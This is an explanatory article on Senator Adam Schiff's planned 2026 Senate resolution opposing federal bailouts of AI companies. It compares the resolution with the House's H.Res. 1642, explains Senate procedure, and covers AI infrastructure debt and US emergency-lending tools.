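# Senator Adam Schiff's resolution against federal bailouts of AI companies

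## What Schiff proposed and what a Senate resolution can do

In November 2026 Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, planned to ask the US Senate to declare that Congress must not rescue AI companies or their investors if the AI boom ends badly. The news site Semafor first reported the plan on November 23, citing one person familiar with it. It said Schiff would introduce a resolution when Congress returned, and that no other senator had introduced one. The House already had a similar and far more detailed measure, H.Res. 1642, which Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Maxine Waters of California introduced on October 29.

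In this debate, a bailout means public money, credit or guarantees that keep a failing company or its investors from bearing their losses. Schiff's planned resolution would state the opinion of the Senate alone and change no law, so it would not outlaw bailouts. Its influence would depend on its wording, how many senators sign or vote for it, and whether lenders and companies believe it.

### The reported wording

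Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) relays a Semafor report that Schiff plans a resolution saying Congress must not "bail out corporations and wealthy investors taking speculative bets on the ..." The public has seen only these two dozen quoted words of the resolution, and they come from an unnamed source. Because "must not" is outside the quotation marks, the actual text may instead use "should not," which would be softer, or "will not," which would be a promise.

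It is also not publicly known whether Schiff's text defines a bailout, or whether it covers loans and guarantees as well as gifts. The phrase "corporations and wealthy investors" easily covers a chipmaker or a hedge fund, but it fits less well with a pension fund that bought data-center bonds or a regional bank that lent to a builder. The House measure rejects bailouts and also demands help for the people a crash would hurt, and Schiff's may or may not do the same.

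The phrase "at the expense of working families" could be read in two ways. It might simply describe every bailout, since taxpayers fund them all, or it might be a condition, so that the resolution would not cover a rescue meant to save jobs or retirement accounts. Lawyers would dispute this in a statute, but no court will have to interpret a non-binding resolution. Still, a senator who backed it in 2026 and then voted for a rescue in 2028 would probably argue that the phrase was a condition.

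As of early December 2026, no news outlet had reported that Schiff had filed the resolution, or reported a number, official text or list of cosponsors for it. This is weak evidence that he had not filed it, because a senator can submit a resolution on a busy day without a press release, and the only trace may be a page in the Congressional Record, the official daily account of proceedings in both chambers.

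The claim that Schiff would be the first senator also holds only in a narrow sense, since he would be first only in putting the position into a resolution on which the Senate could vote. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had taken up the subject a year earlier. The committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025) reports that she wrote to two White House officials, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, on November 18, 2025, asking about any plans to support OpenAI and other AI companies with taxpayer money. Warren described a familiar sequence in which companies take on heavy debt, make risky bets, and then demand a rescue "so the economy does not crash."

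### Schiff's own case

Schiff won his Senate seat in November 2024 after almost 24 years in the House. A former federal prosecutor, he became nationally known as the lead manager, in effect the chief prosecutor, at Donald Trump's first impeachment trial in 2020. He represents California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia have their headquarters, so his resolution opposes bailing out companies that employ his constituents.

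In an earlier article on AI, published in September 2026, Schiff worried about developers losing control of AI agents and favored independent monitors inside the companies. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) said he had spent four years learning about the technology from experts, companies and researchers, many of them in California. Its list of threats included economic disruption but not finance.

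On November 19, Schiff promoted a new op-ed in the *Wall Street Journal*, "No AI Company Is Too Big to Fail", and posted a summary on Substack (Schiff, 2026). He wrote that vast sums have gone into an industry that shows "great promise, but also great peril", including systemic risk to the economy. He argued that Congress must therefore make clear that no AI company is too big to fail and that taxpayers will not fund a bailout.

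*Systemic risk* is the danger that one failure spreads. If an AI company defaults, for example, its lenders could take losses and cut back on other loans, leaving businesses with no connection to AI unable to borrow. A company is *too big to fail* when it is so large, or so connected to others, that people expect the government to prevent its failure.

Schiff's warning about systemic risk is in tension with his opposition to bailouts, because governments ordinarily cite systemic risk to justify a rescue. In 2008, officials defended the bank bailouts by saying that everyone else would suffer without them. If AI companies do threaten the wider economy, refusing to help them will be most painful in the kind of crash Schiff has in mind. His answer seems to be that Congress should "make it clear" now that it will not rescue them, while companies and lenders can still change what they build and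 whom they finance. Getting them to believe it is a separate and difficult problem.

Schiff returned to the subject on December 1 with a video and an accompanying text, *AI Isn't Too Big to Fail* (Schiff, 2026). In the text, he puts investment in AI over the past year at $1 trillion and warns of a possible financial crisis if technology companies cannot pay their investors back. He calls on "Congress and regulators" to make sure that families do not foot the bill, whereas the reported wording of the resolution mentions only Congress. This difference matters because the Federal Reserve and the Treasury have some powers to lend in an emergency without a new vote of Congress.

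The $1 trillion is also a poor measure of the danger of a financial crisis, because it counts all the money invested, and the borrowed share matters far more than the total. If a company spends its own profits on a data center that then stands idle, its shareholders lose money, and the damage may well stop there. If the company borrowed to build it, a creditor is also counting on repayment.

Semafor read Schiff's plan as a sign that Democrats expect attacks on the AI industry's shaky financing to appeal to voters who distrust both AI and corporate power. In an interview that PYMNTS quoted, Schiff said AI "could very well be the dominant issue in the next presidential election."

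### Why AI companies borrow

Training and running large AI models takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, housed in data centers that need their own power supply and cooling. The owner pays for nearly all of this before any customer pays. For years that was manageable, because the builders were mostly very profitable companies. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that big technology firms had largely funded AI infrastructure from their revenues, but that the industry had since come to rely more on complex and opaque financial instruments. West also said that a bailout of the industry was "arguably already underway", a claim that depends on how "bailout" is defined.

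The largest builders are the *hyperscalers*, the few companies with the biggest cloud data centers, which rent out computing power to others. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University policy paper, lists five companies as hyperscalers, namely Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. In March it put their expected capital spending for 2026 at about $700 billion, several times their 2021 spending, and counted more than 3,000 data centers planned or under construction in the United States. Schiff's $1 trillion figure is therefore plausible, since these five companies' expected spending alone equals most of it.

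Spending on that scale has pushed even rich companies to seek outside money. A January 2026 letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, describes how Meta financed a data center called Hyperion. Meta and Blue Owl Capital, a firm that makes private loans, set up a jointly owned company that raised nearly $30 billion, most of it debt. Because the borrower is this legally separate company, the debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet. The letter calls a growing share of such arrangements "convoluted and opaque". The complaint is fair at least in that someone who read only Meta's accounts would underestimate how much money lenders had at risk in the project.

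What happens when a borrower like this gets into trouble depends on the kind of trouble. A company is *illiquid* when it is short of cash now although its assets exceed its debts. It is *insolvent* when it owes more than its assets are worth. Take two invented companies, each with a $5 billion payment due on Friday:

- Company A has data centers worth $100 billion, $1 billion in cash and debts of $80 billion. It is illiquid.
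- Company B has data centers worth $60 billion, $10 billion in cash and debts of $80 billion. It is insolvent.

Company B will make its payment on Friday and Company A will not, yet A is the healthier business. A $4 billion loan would let A pay on time, and A has ample assets to repay it. A loan would not solve B's problem, because B is $10 billion short and somebody has to bear that loss. It falls first on the shareholders and then on the lenders, unless the public covers it.

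In practice, illiquidity can lead to insolvency. Suppose nobody will lend to A and it has to sell its data centers quickly, at three-quarters of their value. It now has $76 billion in assets against $80 billion in debts, so the sale has made it insolvent. Under a second legal test, a company is insolvent if it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, whatever its assets might sell for. Data centers are also hard to value in a slump, when their chips are aging and few buyers want them. A government that intends to help only illiquid companies may therefore be unable to identify them.

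The House measure's title specifies companies "facing insolvency or financial collapse". Schiff's reported phrase, "should the AI industry falter", is broader and would cover a cash shortage as well as a true failure. If the final text keeps that wording, the resolution would oppose a short loan to a company that is low on cash as firmly as a gift to one that has failed. Many economists who dislike bailouts would still want to allow the loan.

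### How a simple resolution moves

The planned measure is a *simple resolution*, a statement adopted by one chamber of Congress and labeled S.Res. in the Senate or H.Res. in the House. A simple resolution opens with a preamble of "Whereas" clauses that set out facts and grievances, and ends with one or more "Resolved" clauses that state what the chamber thinks.

The Congressional Record (2025) for December 17, 2025 includes an example of a resolution with a theme close to Schiff's. Its preamble warns of mortgage crises and bank insolvencies and says that falling property values led to the Great Recession. Its single operative sentence has the Senate recognize that climate change portends large declines in home values in exposed regions and a broader recession, but it doesn't require anyone to act. On the same page, Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island and several Democratic cosponsors submit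 another resolution, S.Res. 556, on the strain that climate risk puts on Florida's insurance market.

A resolution like Schiff's would go through these steps:

1. A senator submits the text while the Senate is in session. It gets a number, and the Congressional Record prints it. One sponsor is enough. Cosponsors can join then or later.
2. The Senate either takes it up at once, which requires that no senator object, or sends it to a committee. For a measure on corporate rescues the likely choice is the Banking Committee.
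3. The committee can hold a hearing, amend the text and send it back to the full Senate. It can also leave it alone, and that is how most contested resolutions end.
4. On the floor the Senate adopts it by *unanimous consent*, meaning that nobody objects, or by a vote. A vote needs only a simple majority, but opponents can keep the debate going, and it takes 60 of the 100 senators to cut them off.
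5. If the Senate adopts the resolution, the process is over. Neither the House nor the president has any part in it.

Sponsors announce a resolution before it is introduced, numbered and referred to a committee, and the gap can be short or long. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) reports that Casar and Waters unveiled their "nonbinding measure" on October 28. The draft text (Casar, 2026) still had blanks for the number and committee. A day later, the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026) announced its introduction with the support of 11 more Democrats.

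The Senate can adopt uncontroversial resolutions quickly by unanimous consent. wtfvote.us' *What Happened in Congress on Thursday?* (2026) records that on February 26, 2026 the Senate received, considered and adopted S.Res. 617, which supports Career and Technical Education Month, in one step. A floor log from the Senate Press Gallery shows senators adopting two more resolutions in a single batch, one for Wreaths Across America and one for National Miners Day. A resolution that accuses corporations and wealthy investors of speculating at the expense of working families will not pass this way. Any senator can block unanimous consent by objecting, without giving a reason.

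Some resolutions about AI draw support from both parties. In November 2025, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, put forward a resolution in favor of keeping advanced AI chips out of China. Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025) described it as still unnumbered, as Schiff's measure was when Semafor wrote about it. The following month, President Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell the H200, an older but still powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. The executive branch controls export licensing, so even a unanimous Senate resolution could not have stopped him. Similarly, the officials who would decide on emergency lending during a crash do not need the Senate's approval.

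### Stronger forms that Schiff could have chosen

Congress has four main kinds of measure, and they differ in who has to agree and in what follows.

| Form | Who must adopt it | Does it go to the president? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple resolution (S.Res., H.Res.) | One chamber | No | States that chamber's view or governs its own business |
| Concurrent resolution (S.Con.Res., H.Con.Res.) | Both chambers | No | States a shared view or settles joint business, such as the yearly budget plan |
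| Joint resolution (S.J.Res., H.J.Res.) | Both chambers | Yes, unless it proposes a constitutional amendment | Becomes law if signed |
| Bill (S., H.R.) | Both chambers | Yes | Becomes law if signed |

If the president vetoes a bill or joint resolution, two-thirds of each chamber can still make it law.

Despite the similar name, a joint resolution can become law, unlike a simple resolution. In 2025 Tim Kaine of Virginia used S.J.Res. 71 to try to end the national emergency that Trump had declared over energy. Had it become law, it would also have ended the powers that depended on the emergency. The Congressional Record shows Kaine asking the presiding officer to carry out an earlier order of the Senate, which took the measure out of committee and put it before the full chamber. The law on national emergencies gives such measures a fast track to a vote, but no comparable law exists for a statement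 about bailouts.

A concurrent resolution would express the position of both chambers and so carry more weight, but it would still be only a statement, and the chambers would first have to reconcile the House text with Schiff's. Congress would need to pass a bill or a joint resolution to forbid a bailout, perhaps one that narrowed the emergency powers of the Federal Reserve or the Treasury. Even then, a later Congress could repeal the ban and fund a bailout in the same week.

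A simple resolution can have binding force if it changes a chamber's own rules. The Senate could in principle adopt a rule that let any senator block a bill containing aid to a failing AI company unless 60 senators voted to waive the objection. That rule would bind the Senate but not the Federal Reserve. It would also be harder to pass than an ordinary resolution, because ending debate on a change to the Senate's standing rules takes two-thirds of the senators voting. Nothing in the reported wording suggests that Schiff has this in mind.

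Schiff's choice of the weakest form makes practical sense. A simple resolution doesn't need Trump's signature or the House's agreement, and it is quick to write and short enough to quote in a campaign. Senators who would hesitate to take away the Federal Reserve's emergency powers can vote for it easily because it changes no law. That will bring in votes, but it also means a lender can infer less from them about what the same senators would do in a panic.

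### The calendar after the midterms

Schiff proposed the resolution during a crowded lame-duck session. Democrats won both chambers in the elections of November 3, 2026, but Republicans control the 119th Congress until it ends on January 3, 2027. Political Wire's *Republicans Have One Last Shot to Pass Their Agenda* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that some Republicans wanted to work weekends and holidays to confirm nominees and pass bills before the handover.

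When members returned at the end of November, they had less than three weeks of scheduled work left, according to Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026). They had to agree on government funding by December 11 or face a shutdown. The annual defense bill, the farm bill, nominations and a ban on stock trading by members of Congress were also pending. Republican leaders had little reason to give floor time to a Democrat's statement of opinion, and any one Republican could block an attempt to pass it without a vote. Schiff could submit the resolution in December and collect cosponsors and some press coverage, but he could hardly expect the Senate to adopt it.

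Bills and resolutions that Congress has not finished by January 3 lapse, however far they have advanced. To revive one, a sponsor has to introduce the text again in the new Congress, where it gets a new number. H.Res. 1642 faces the same deadline. Schiff's term runs until January 2031, so he can reintroduce his resolution in the 120th Congress.

He would find a friendlier Senate, but reports differ on the size of the Democratic majority. On election night, Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026) reported a net gain of four seats and a majority of at least 51 to 49. Almost four weeks later, Newsroom America's *Congress Returns to Lame-Duck Session Facing Dec. 11 Shutdown Deadline* (2026), drawing on *Newsweek*, reported nine flipped seats, which would give Democrats 56 if they lost none of their own.

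With either 51 or 56 seats, Democrats will take control of the early steps. Their majority leader will decide which measures reach the floor, and their members will chair the committees. Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, is next in line to lead that committee, which is the most likely to receive Schiff's resolution. Ending debate over a determined objection takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need nine Republican votes if they hold 51 seats, or four if they hold 56.

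The House has no such hurdle, and a bare majority there can bring a resolution to the floor and adopt it the same day. Manríquez (2026) reports in *'Let Them Fail'* that Waters is expected to chair the Financial Services Committee, which oversees banks and the Federal Reserve. A reintroduced House resolution could therefore pass early in 2027 while Schiff's was still waiting for Republican votes. To write a ban into law, Democrats would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

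## What the House resolution says, clause by clause

H.Res. 1642 is much more detailed than the one reported sentence of Schiff's resolution. It names the agencies that should not help failing AI companies, the tools they should not use, and the people who should get public money in a crash. But its wording is loose, and in some important cases it is hard to tell whether the House would be opposing a rescue.

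Casar and Waters unveiled the resolution on October 28. *House Progressives Throw Down a Marker* (Dayen, 2026) described it as a "sense of the House" measure, the usual name for a statement of the chamber's opinion. *Ranking Member Maxine Waters and Congressional Progressive Caucus Chair Greg Casar Lead* (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2026) says it was introduced on October 29. Eleven other Democrats were original sponsors: Jan Schakowsky, Jesús García, Delia Ramirez and Danny Davis of Illinois, Rashida Tlaib of Michigan, André Carson of Indiana, Chris Deluzio of Pennsylvania, Brad Sherman of California, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, Pramila Jayapal of Washington and Analilia Mejia of New Jersey. With Casar and Waters, they make up about 3 percent of the House.

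### The case in the preamble

Casar's draft for the U.S. House of Representatives opens with 23 "Whereas" clauses. Manríquez, who posted the official print, quotes its main clause on rescues, and the wording matches the draft.

Roughly half of the preamble is about earlier crises, mainly the 2008 crisis. The sponsors argue that reckless lending caused the crash, that the federal government then rescued the lenders with trillions of dollars, and that almost nobody responsible went to prison or gave back the profits. They add that homeowners and workers got too little help and that the recovery took most of a decade. They conclude that rescues without punishment or reform create "incentives for excessive risk-taking", which economists call *moral hazard*. They then argue that AI could cause a crash at least as bad as the one in 2008.

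They put the wealth lost in the 2008 crisis at as much as $30.2 trillion, or $149,000 per working-age adult. The two numbers are consistent, since they imply about 203 million such adults. But household wealth fell by well under $20 trillion in the crisis itself, so the $30.2 trillion presumably includes wealth that people would have gained if growth had continued.

The preamble cites no sources for its figures on AI. The best-known figure is that AI-related stocks have produced "as much as 75 percent" of the returns of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, since October 2022. That figure probably comes from Michael Cembalest, a J.P. Morgan strategist, who published the same percentage in September 2025, counting from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. If so, the estimate was a year old when the sponsors used it.

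The figure means that if the index rose by 100 points, AI-related companies supplied up to 75 of them. It does not mean that these companies make up 75 percent of the index. It also depends heavily on two choices:

- The starting date. October 2022 was the bottom of a long fall in share prices that had hit technology companies especially hard. Part of their later gain was a recovery that had little to do with AI.
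- The list of companies. Microsoft and Amazon belong on any such list, but they also sell office software and groceries, and the calculation credits all of their gains to AI.

The percentage is therefore decent evidence that investors' recent gains came from a small group of companies, but much weaker evidence that AI alone produced them.

Next, the sponsors write that one AI company is worth about 16 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, while the leading technology company of the 1990s was worth less than 6 percent. They don't name either company, but the first is probably the chipmaker Nvidia. They also write that "10 or fewer" AI-related giants are together worth more than $27 trillion, or over 80 percent of GDP. That implies a GDP of somewhat less than $34 trillion, so 16 percent would be a little over $5 trillion, a plausible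 value for Nvidia.

The 1990s figure looks slightly wrong. Microsoft, then the most valuable technology company, peaked at roughly $620 billion in December 1999, which was just over 6 percent of a GDP a little under $10 trillion. Any mistake hardly matters, because 16 percent would still be more than double that share.

Comparing a company's market value with GDP is a bigger problem. Market value is a stock, an amount at one moment, and it reflects all the profits that investors expect in the years ahead. GDP is a flow, the output of a single year. If a family earns $100,000 a year and owns a $400,000 house, the house is worth 400 percent of the family's income, but that figure is not the house's share of the family's economy. In the same way, $27 trillion in market value does not mean that ten companies account for 80 percent of the US economy. The companies also earn much of their money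 abroad, where it does not count toward US GDP.

The ratio is still somewhat useful for comparing periods, because the same flaw affects both. It shows that investors now have far more riding on a single technology company than they did in 1999, but it cannot show whether the price is too high, since a company with much larger profits deserves a higher price. The price-to-earnings ratio, which divides share prices by yearly profits, is better for that. The sponsors write that, by this measure, the market is "almost as high" as at the peak of the 1990s bubble. Analysts calculate the ratio using past, expected or ten-year average profits, and the preamble doesn't specify which.

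Share prices are also a poor guide to who would need a rescue. The preamble describes the ten giants as "posting record profits", and companies like that can survive a steep fall in their share prices. Borrowers with small revenues are more likely to go bankrupt, but the preamble is vague about them. It says AI-related firms hold "trillions of dollars in debt", much of it from private credit, meaning loans by funds and other lenders outside the public markets. Whether "trillions" is right depends on which companies count as AI-related and whether the figure includes all their debt or only debt for AI.

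The resolution also says that borrowing for data centers is "multiples higher than projected revenues", without specifying which year's revenues. This again compares a stock (debt) with a flow (revenue). The ratio alone doesn't establish a problem, since many sound mortgages are several times the owner's yearly income and are repaid over decades. Data centers have less time because their chips lose value within years, so the complaint may well be justified.

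The sponsors' complaint that the costs and revenues of major AI firms "are not publicly available" was already partly out of date. Three days before they introduced the resolution, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. Dayen reports that it showed revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and a loss of $80.7 billion, much of which the company attributed to an accounting change. The complaint still applied to developers that had published no such accounts.

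The remaining points concern harm the boom may already be causing. The sponsors blame data centers for higher electricity bills and say AI is drawing investment away from the rest of the economy, citing a drop of more than 25 percent in factory construction investment from its 2024 peak. However, federal subsidies for chip plants had helped create that peak, and spending would have dropped anyway as builders finished the plants.

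### What the House would oppose

The operative part begins with three overlapping statements of what the House "opposes". They differ in whose actions they cover and which companies they would deny help.

| Clause | Whose action | Who should not get help | Limit on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1(A) | Anyone's ("any measure") | Insolvent AI-related firms; also senior executives who would otherwise face accountability | None |
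| 1(B) | Any federal agency, including the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Insolvent AI-related firms, and financial firms with exposure to AI | Help that keeps the business running or prevents its orderly resolution |
| 1(C) | The federal government | Insolvent AI-related firms | Money that prevents orderly resolution or bankruptcy |

Clause 1(B), the most specific, lists emergency lending under Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund, direct capital injections, and debt guarantees, and ends with "or otherwise". The first two are the emergency powers that need no new vote of Congress. "Or otherwise" extends the clause to tools that don't exist yet, but only if they amount to "special assistance", which the clause does not define. A bank's routine overnight loan from the Federal Reserve presumably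 would not count as special assistance.

Clause 1(B) is also the only one of the three that mentions financial firms. Under it, the House would oppose a Treasury purchase of shares in a bank that failed because of its AI loans. Clauses 1(A) and 1(C) would not apply unless the bank itself counted as AI-related.

Much depends on the purpose of the lending. In a panic, officials usually say they are lending to keep credit flowing to everyone rather than to save one company. Suppose the Federal Reserve offered to buy bonds from any large US company with a good credit rating, and a struggling data-center owner sold it $10 billion of them. The program would help that owner stay in business, but the Federal Reserve could truthfully say that it had not set up the program to rescue insolvent AI firms.

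This is a serious gap, because the preamble criticizes such broad programs. Its list of the 2008 rescues includes the Treasury's guarantee of money market funds and the Federal Reserve's purchase of more than $1 trillion in mortgage-backed securities. Neither was an offer to one named company. If the sponsors want the House to oppose an AI version of those programs, the operative clauses do not clearly do that.

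The long title is broader in some ways. In it, Congress refuses extra money and "exceptional regulatory support" to any company or financial institution pushed to insolvency or "financial collapse" by stress in the AI market. Regulatory support might mean letting a bank delay recognizing its losses, which costs the Treasury nothing at first but helps the bank stay open. None of the three clauses mentions regulatory support, though "or otherwise" in 1(B) might cover it.

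### What the House would affirm

Under clause 2(A), insolvent AI-related firms should close or reorganize "through ordinary bankruptcy processes", and insolvent financial firms should go through the existing legal procedures for such firms. This position is milder than "let them fail" may sound, because a company that reorganizes in bankruptcy can keep its staff, customers and data centers, while its shareholders lose their stake and its lenders accept less than they are owed.

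Clause 2(B) adds that these proceedings should promote competition, support workers and consumers, prioritize people with pensions and retirement funds, and avoid further concentration in the technology or financial industry. These aims are in tension with the word "ordinary", because bankruptcy law already sets the order of payment and gives no general priority to a pension fund that bought a failed company's shares.

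Under clause 2(C), senior executives "found to have taken excessive risks, violated fiduciary duties ..." should be held accountable under civil and criminal law, pay penalties, and return their gains and anything they bought with them. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put the company's interests ahead of one's own. The draft's list of what must be returned includes mansions, yachts, private aircraft, art and survival bunkers. According to Manríquez, the list also includes shares that executives have not yet fully earned and golden parachutes, the large payments some executives receive on leaving.

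The first of the three grounds, taking excessive risks, goes beyond Casar's description of the measure. In the statement the Congressional Progressive Caucus published, he said that "executives who commit fraud should be held accountable." Taking excessive risks is usually not a crime, and an executive can make a disastrous bet honestly, with the board's approval. Luckey says the provision is aimed at unlawful conduct and notes that prosecutors would need evidence of a violation. Clause 2(C) doesn't specify who would decide that a risk was excessive, or how.

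In Manríquez's account, the final clauses support federal spending to create jobs and protect state and local payrolls, along with unemployment insurance, food aid and help with rent and housing. They also call for *automatic stabilizers*, programs whose spending rises in a downturn without a new vote, and for aid targeted at low-income households, people close to retirement and underserved communities. The caucus's summary also includes reforms to prevent future bubbles, such as new disclosure rules, which Luckey says would cover the AI industry's debt and its arrangements with lenders.

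This part is much less precise than the part on rescues, where the sponsors identify an emergency lending power by its section number. Neither the caucus nor Manríquez mentions an amount of aid, a level of unemployment that would trigger it, or a way to pay for it. A statement of opinion does not need these details, but they would be the hard part of any bill, since members who agree on "robust" unemployment insurance can still disagree by hundreds of billions of dollars on how much to spend.

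The protection of retirement savers also makes the principle behind the resolution less clear. The caucus wants to protect pension and retirement fund holders who may face "devastating losses" if the bubble collapses. Many of them own shares in AI companies through index funds. If the government made up their losses, it would be using public money to spare investors the cost of a bad investment. That is a bailout in the sense used here, though of much more sympathetic investors. It would not be a bailout if the government only made sure that they received their proper share in bankruptcy, or raised their other benefits.

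### Three companies that test the wording

Neither the preamble nor the clauses on rescues define "artificial intelligence-related" firm. An AI developer clearly qualifies, and Nvidia should too if it is the "artificial intelligence firm" whose value the preamble compares with GDP. But the term could also cover a cloud company, a builder of data centers, a utility that built a power plant for a data center, or a carmaker working on self-driving cars. Even for the clearest examples, whether the clauses apply depends on what "insolvent" means and which words it modifies.

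Suppose an AI developer owes $200 billion and its assets would sell for $50 billion. This is the clearest case the resolution covers: the House would oppose a federal loan, guarantee or purchase of shares to keep the developer alive. The government could still get around the resolution by buying shares a few months earlier, while the developer appeared solvent, or by having a federal agency sign a very large contract for the developer's services. The contract would count as a "measure to rescue" only if its purpose was to save the company rather than to buy something the agency needed.

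The text is less clear once the developer is in bankruptcy. Companies that reorganize usually need a new loan to pay staff and suppliers in the meantime. If private lenders refused and the Treasury stepped in, the loan would not conflict with 1(C), since it would not prevent bankruptcy. But it would conflict with 1(B), which opposes assistance for the "sustainment" of a firm's operations. A member might still support the loan so that hospitals could keep using the developer's models while the court looked for a buyer.

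Company A in the earlier example is a solvent chipmaker short of cash. All three clauses on rescues refer to "insolvent" AI-related firms, so the House would be opposing an emergency loan to Company A only if that word covers firms that cannot pay on time, as well as firms whose debts exceed their assets. The sponsors evidently know the difference, because the preamble describes firms that faced "insolvency or illiquidity" in 2008. Their use of only the first term in the operative clauses suggests that they left out cash shortages on purpose. But the long title refers to "financial collapse", which suggests a broader meaning, so the choice may have been careless.

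The wording of clause 1(B) leaves unclear whether the House would oppose special assistance to a solvent bank with AI loans. The clause opposes such assistance to "insolvent artificial intelligence-related firms or financial firms with exposure" to the AI sector. If "insolvent" applies to both kinds of firm, the House would not object to helping a solvent bank. If it applies only to AI-related firms, the House would oppose special assistance to any bank with AI exposure, however healthy.

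The wording gives the second reading some support. The clause repeats the word "firms", which suggests two separate groups. If the adjectives at the start applied to both, the banks would also have to be "artificial intelligence-related", and the words about exposure would be unnecessary. But the second reading leads to an extreme result. The clause sets no minimum exposure, and almost every large US bank lends to technology companies, their suppliers or the funds that finance them. On this reading, the House would be opposing emergency loans to nearly the whole banking system, even in a panic that started elsewhere.

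The sponsors therefore probably meant the first reading. Clause 2(A) refers to "insolvent financial firms", and 1(B) itself is about help that prevents a firm's orderly resolution, which solvent banks don't ordinarily face. Luckey also read the measure as covering financial institutions that face insolvency because of their AI investments. The Congressional Progressive Caucus's summary mentions only insolvent AI companies in connection with special assistance and doesn't mention banks at all.

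Regulators and bank lenders might want to know which reading is right, since refusing help could do the most damage when a solvent bank faces a run. If Casar and Waters reintroduce the measure in January, they could settle the question by adding "insolvent" before "financial firms" too.

### The House text and Schiff's sentence

Both measures oppose using public money to rescue companies after an AI crash, and both contrast those companies with ordinary people. The resolution that Political Wire quotes uses the phrase "working families", and the title of the House resolution uses "all harmed Americans".

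Judging from the reported sentence of Schiff's resolution, only the House text names agencies and lending powers, sends failed companies to bankruptcy court, demands repayment from executives and promises aid to households. Schiff's sentence is broader in two respects. The word "falter" would cover the chipmaker that is short of cash. The sentence also lists "wealthy investors" among those Congress must not bail out, whereas the House clauses on rescues refer only to firms and their executives. If the government bought a failed developer's bonds from hedge funds at full price after the developer had entered bankruptcy, it would plainly go against Schiff's wording. The House clauses oppose rescuing the developer, and the government could argue that it had not done so.

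Until Schiff's full text is public, nobody can compare how the two measures treat emergency lending by federal agencies, solvent banks with AI loans, or aid to households.

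## What counts as a bailout, and which rescues the law already allows

People use the word "bailout" for things as different as a loan that saves a failing company and a tax break for a thriving one, and H.Res. 1642 does not define it. Here it has a narrow meaning, help that spares a failing company or its investors their losses. US law forbids some bailouts of this kind, lets officials carry out others on their own authority, and requires a vote of Congress for the rest.

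### Three tests for a bailout

A measure must meet three conditions to count as a bailout. The recipient must be failing, or close to it. The terms must be better than private lenders or buyers would offer. And the measure must spare somebody at least part of a loss they would otherwise have taken.

In *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?* (2024), Lucas, a finance professor at MIT, similarly defines a bailout as a transfer of value triggered by financial distress. The transfer can come through a subsidy, a new law or an *implicit guarantee*, which is a rescue that lenders expect although no law promises it. Lucas excludes help that the recipients paid for in advance through a fair premium, as with fire insurance, and help whose full cost the government can credibly recover from the industry afterward.

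The terms of a rescue are hard to judge because the government usually gets something of value for its money. The subsidy is only the amount it overpays. During the 2008 crisis, the Treasury paid U.S. Bancorp $6.6 billion for securities worth about $6.3 billion, by the estimates Lucas uses. It also paid Citigroup $20 billion for securities worth about half that. Both banks received a "capital injection", but the subsidy was about 5 percent of the money for U.S. Bancorp and 50 percent for Citigroup.

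A rescue can include a subsidy even when the government gets its money back. *Federal Reserve*, a March 2020 report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, notes that the central bank earned more than $30 billion on its emergency lending in that crisis and lost nothing. Yet Lucas estimates that these emergency programs carried a $21 billion subsidy when they opened, because private lenders would have charged more to take the same risks. A profit is therefore a weak defense of a rescue, because it does not show that the government charged a fair price for the risk it took.

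The people who avoid a loss in a bailout are often the company's creditors rather than its owners. Suppose a failing AI developer has $50 billion of bonds outstanding, which trade at 40 cents on the dollar because investors expect a default. If the government guarantees the bonds, their value rises from $20 billion to about $50 billion. The bondholders gain that $30 billion even if the government takes every share from the shareholders and fires the management. Lucas finds that, in practice, the gains go to existing lenders and uninsured depositors once a crisis has begun, while in normal times the expectation of a rescue lowers borrowing costs, which benefits shareholders and customers.

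These tests separate a bailout from other kinds of government support that resemble it. A *subsidy* goes to a company whether or not it is in trouble, usually to get more of something the government wants, such as chip factories. Under a *purchase contract*, the government pays the going price for goods or services it can use. In an *equity investment*, the government buys shares, and it gives nothing away if it pays what they are worth.

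The fourth is ordinary central-bank lending. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability and terms of credit* (2022), any sound bank can borrow from the Federal Reserve, usually overnight, and a weaker bank can sometimes borrow at a higher rate. The Federal Reserve was founded partly to make such loans. An AI developer cannot get them because it is not a bank.

### Emergency lending after Dodd-Frank

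The federal government has five main tools for a financial rescue, and only two of them need a vote of Congress.

| Tool | Who decides | Who can get help | Must Congress vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency lending under Section 13(3) | At least five members of the Federal Reserve Board, with the Treasury secretary's approval | Solvent participants in a broad program | No |
| Exchange Stabilization Fund | The Treasury secretary, with the president's approval | Almost anyone, but the fund is small | No |
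| FDIC debt guarantees | The FDIC and the Federal Reserve Board by two-thirds votes, with the Treasury secretary's consent | Solvent banks, their holding companies and affiliates | Yes, by joint resolution |
| FDIC systemic-risk exception | The Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, on the advice of two-thirds of both boards | Depositors and other creditors of a failed bank | No |
| New appropriation | Congress and the president | Anyone Congress chooses | Yes |

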